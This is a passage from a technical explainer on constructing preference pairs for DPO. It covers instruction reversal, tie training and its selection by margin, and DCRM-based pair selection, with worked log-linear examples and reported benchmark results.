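Huang and colleagues sampled five answers per turn from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in conversations of up to five turns, and used GPT-4o-mini to check every answer against every instruction. They also added a small term to the DPO loss that requires a larger margin when the answers differ on more instructions. On SysBench, a test of following instructions over several turns, the model's average score was 52.1 before training, 62.5 after DPO and 67.1 after training with their method. Across four models, their method scored 1.1 to 7.2 points higher than DPO.

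With 5,000 pairs for each method, the model trained with this method followed every instruction in 70.9% of cases, compared with 66.7% for DPO. The gain is therefore not explained by the method producing more pairs from the same samples.

Reversal mainly reduces the amount of sampling needed. For prompts with five or more instructions, five samples included an answer that followed all of them only 23% of the time. Having GPT-4o-mini revise the best sample raised this to just 28%. Reversal can make any answer comply, as long as the reversed instruction is correct.

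The researchers checked 500 reversals by hand and found 85.2% perfect and another 4% acceptable. Of the rest, 8.4% were wrong and 2.4% involved instructions with no opposite, such as "The target audience is high school girls." One wrong reversal changed "Replies must end with an exclamation mark" to a rule that they must end with a period, so a reply ending in a question mark breaks both rules. If 89.2% of reversals are at least acceptable and errors are independent, a prompt with three reversed instructions has a 71% chance of containing no bad reversals.

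Reversing a rule can't create a difference between the answers. If both exceed 200 words, both break the original rule and follow the reversed one, so the pair still provides no training signal about length. The method also doesn't suit behavior that should never depend on the prompt. One of Huang and colleagues' examples is an instruction to send users with heart attack symptoms to a medical institution. Reversing it would reward the model for leaving that advice out.

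### Adding ties

The methods above teach a wanted behavior by building pairs whose answers differ in it. Tie training, proposed by Moya and colleagues, stops the model from learning an unwanted behavior. The developer adds pairs of equally good answers that differ in that behavior and picks the winner of each pair at random, without changing the loss function.

Suppose we add ten ties to the earlier example of ten pairs, and the answers in each tie differ only by one unit of length. In the log-linear model, the length weight falls from $0.80/\beta$ to $0.35/\beta$, and the accuracy weight stays at $0.80/\beta$. With thirty ties, the length weight falls to $0.17/\beta$ and the accuracy weight is $0.82/\beta$. This method keeps all ten original pairs, whereas balancing would have required discarding some.

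Moya and colleagues tested ties on a hotel-choice task where irrelevant attributes such as lobby size had misled a model trained with standard DPO. For each tie, they looked for two hotels of nearly equal quality whose irrelevant attributes differed as much as possible. The table gives the percentage of test pairs in which the model picked the better hotel.

| Training | Same correlation as in training | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
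|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 92 | 74 | 64 |
| DPO with ties | 92 | 83 | 87 |

A model that ignored the irrelevant attributes would score about the same on all three tests, so the ties seem to have removed much, but not all, of the problem. In a similar experiment with a small neural network, adding more ordinary pairs did not help, but accuracy under a reversed correlation rose from about 25% to about 70% when a quarter of the pairs were ties.

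The hard part is finding answers that really are equally good. Approximate ties worked in the hotel experiment, which had a formula for quality. Real data have no such formula, and Moya and colleagues describe constructing ties automatically as an open problem. Developers could easily collect ties by letting labelers mark pairs as equally good and keeping those pairs.

#### Choosing which ties to use

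*Selective Tie Learning*, from October 2026, describes how to train on fewer ties, since training on many takes a lot of compute. A tie whose margin is already zero has no effect, so Moya and colleagues first train a model on the ordinary pairs and use it to compute the margin of every candidate tie. They keep the ties with the largest margins in either direction, then train a new model from the original starting point on the ordinary pairs and the selected ties.

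Under simplifying assumptions about how the candidates vary, the expected benefit of a tie with margin $m$ is provably proportional to $m\tanh(m/2)$. A tie with a margin of 2 therefore has about 76 times the expected benefit of one with a margin of 0.2.

The experiments used a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and two tasks. One was a new version of the hotel choice. In the other, the safer of two answers always won, and the researchers inserted emoji so that the safer answer usually had more emoji than the other in training and fewer in the test. To make a tie, they paired a safe answer with the same answer with the emoji removed. The table shows accuracy with the correlation reversed, after training with 500 ties.

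| Selection of ties | Hotels | Emoji |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 74.6 | 59.3 |
| Largest margin | 92.1 | 68.4 |

On hotels, training on 300 selected ties did better than training on 750 random ones. A more elaborate method, which estimates each tie's influence from gradients and the curvature of the loss, did about as well on hotels but worse on emoji. The simple selection rule therefore seems good enough.

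Selection makes the final training run shorter, but the developer still has to build all the candidates and train an extra model to rank them. On real data, a large margin may mean that one answer really is better, and a random label would then weaken a preference the model should keep. The experiments mostly avoided this risk because the tied answers differed only in irrelevant details.

### Selecting from answers that already exist

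A developer with several answers to each prompt can look for better pairs among them before writing anything new. The usual choice is the answer with the highest reward model score and the one with the lowest. Huang and Goyal instead score every possible pair by its distance-calibrated reward margin (DCRM),

$$\frac{\sigma(r_\Delta)-0.5}{e_\Delta+p_\Delta+1},$$

where $r_\Delta$ is the difference in reward, $e_\Delta$ is the number of token edits that turn one answer into the other, and $p_\Delta$ is the difference between their log-probabilities under the starting model. The numerator stands for useful difference and the denominator for difference of any kind.

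Suppose one pair has a reward difference of 1, an edit distance of 400 and a log-probability difference of 30. Its score is $0.231/431$, or 0.00054. Another pair has a reward difference of only 0.8, but its edit distance is 250 and its log-probability difference is 20. Its score is 0.00070, so the method picks it over the first pair.

Reselecting pairs in this way raised the AlpacaEval score of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct from 22.8 to 24.8 when the pairs came from its own answers, and from 20.0 to 24.5 when they came from two other models' answers. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, with pairs from its own answers, the score rose only from 22.36 to 22.41. Huang and Goyal suspect that this model's answers were already so alike that the usual method had found nearly the best pairs.

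The calculation takes little compute once the answers and reward scores exist. But it won't find pairs that teach a behavior the reward model doesn't measure. It can also exclude useful pairs whose answers share few tokens. A Korean answer and its English translation, for example, have a large edit distance, so the method would usually pass over them even though the pair teaches language choice. A developer who wants such pairs has to reserve them before selecting the rest.

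### How far apart the two answers should be

CLAIR and DCRM both favor answers that are close together, but other results suggest that a larger gap is better. Huang and colleagues trained a model on three sets of 5,000 pairs whose answers differed on different numbers of instructions. The model followed 80.9% of instructions after training on pairs that differed on one instruction, 82.9% after training on pairs that differed on two, and 83.2% after training on pairs that differed on three or more. They suggest that a single mistake by the judge can reverse a gap of one instruction, but a large gap survives an occasional mistake. Geng and colleagues also found that training worked better as the difference in quality grew, up to a point.

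A good pair is close but still differs in useful ways. When Huang and Goyal dropped the reward from their formula and selected the closest pairs, those pairs lost the useful differences along with the useless ones, and Llama-2-7B-Chat scored only 14.8 on AlpacaEval. Its score was 12.6 before training and 22.4 with the full formula.

Training on near-identical answers also risks gradient entanglement, in which the probabilities of both answers fall together. This may be why CLAIR's pairs did better with APO-zero than with DPO. Entanglement can't fully explain DPO's results, though, because DPO did even worse on GPT-4 Turbo's separate answers, which were less similar.

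With distant answers, the model can learn the wrong difference, as may have happened in *More is Less* when models trained to prefer GPT-4o's answers to their own. In another experiment, Huang and Goyal isolated the role of labels by taking one answer to each prompt from a Gemma model and one from a Mistral model, then labeling the same pairs in two ways. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct's score fell from 14.2 to 10.3 when Gemma's answer always won, but rose to 20.0 when a reward model picked the winner.

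Gemma still won about 70% of the pairs under the second rule, but its style no longer predicted every label. The reward model's labels were presumably more accurate too, so the experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed. When Gemma always won, the chosen answers had more emoji, and the trained model picked up stylistic habits like this.

The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to, because they concern different distances between answers. Huang and colleagues counted only differences in properties they wanted to teach, and one model wrote both answers, so a larger gap added useful differences without adding a second writer's habits. A good pair therefore differs a lot in the wanted property and little in everything else. A Korean answer and its faithful English translation are such a pair, even though nearly every token differs.

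If the answers must come from different models, the developer can balance the pairs so that neither model's style predicts which answer wins. In half of the pairs, the stronger model writes a good answer that wins. In the other half, the developer tells the stronger model to break the wanted behavior, and the weaker model's answer wins. This requires a weaker model that shows the behavior at least some of the time, and a check that its answers deserve to win.

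For small edits, a loss that supports the chosen answer's probability is a sensible precaution if that answer is good enough to imitate.

### Correcting a habit the model already has

In DPO, ties tend to preserve the reference model's habits, so they won't shorten the answers of a model that already writes too much.

Training a separate reward model on the ties only partly avoids this. A reward model is trained without a reference model, so the ties push the effect of length on its scores toward zero. But reinforcement learning then starts from the same model that writes long answers, and a reward that doesn't depend on length won't train it to write less.

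Pairs that always favor the same side can correct an existing habit, but they can also overshoot, as they did in Geng and colleagues' experiment with section headings. Overshooting matters less for response language, because a model can hardly answer Korean prompts in Korean too often, but it matters a great deal for behaviors that can be overdone, such as ending an answer with a question to the user.

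Suppose a model does that in 10% of its answers and the developer wants about half. In the log-linear model, if the answers in each pair differ only in this respect and training runs to its optimum, it multiplies the odds of ending with a question by

$$\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1/\beta},$$

where $q$ is the share of pairs in which the answer with the question wins. The odds have to rise from 1 to 9 to an even chance, which is a factor of 9. With $\beta=1$, the answer with the question should win 90% of the pairs. With $\beta=0.1$, it should win only 55%, and a share of 90% would make the model end practically every answer with a question. If that answer wins every time, no finite weight is large enough to minimize the loss.

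Real training usually stops long before the optimum, so this formula can't set the proportion exactly. It still shows why a few pairs in the other direction are useful, and why a ratio that worked at one value of $\beta$ can fail at another. A developer can measure how often the behavior occurs at several checkpoints and stop when it is frequent enough. Better still, the pairs can show when the behavior is appropriate. For example, the response that asks a question might be preferred after a vague request and rejected after a request for a date.

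### Properties nobody listed

An audit counts only the behaviors on its list, and a reviser changes only what its instructions mention. If the developers of an English-language model never think about Korean, they won't include it in the audit, and every pair may be in English.

Ties offer some protection here. A developer can vary many aspects of an answer while keeping its quality the same or, as Moya and colleagues suggest, build tie-like pairs from answers to different prompts. Such ties limit the model's reliance on any unwanted property that differs between the answers, even if nobody has named it. They don't affect a property that all the answers share, and answers written by one model are likely to share many habits.

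Another safeguard is to compare the model's answers from before and after training. Huang and Goyal did this on 200 test prompts. As with their training pairs, a judge named the three main differences between the two answers. When the training pairs consisted of Llama-2-7B-Chat's own answers, 30% of the differences the judge found were relevant improvements. When the preferred answer in training always came from Gemma and the rejected one from Mistral, 19% were.

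The judge doesn't need a list of properties to notice a change, so the comparison can reveal effects that the developer never considered. But it can only reveal effects that appear on the test prompts. If those are all in English, for example, it can't reveal that the model has started answering Korean users in English.
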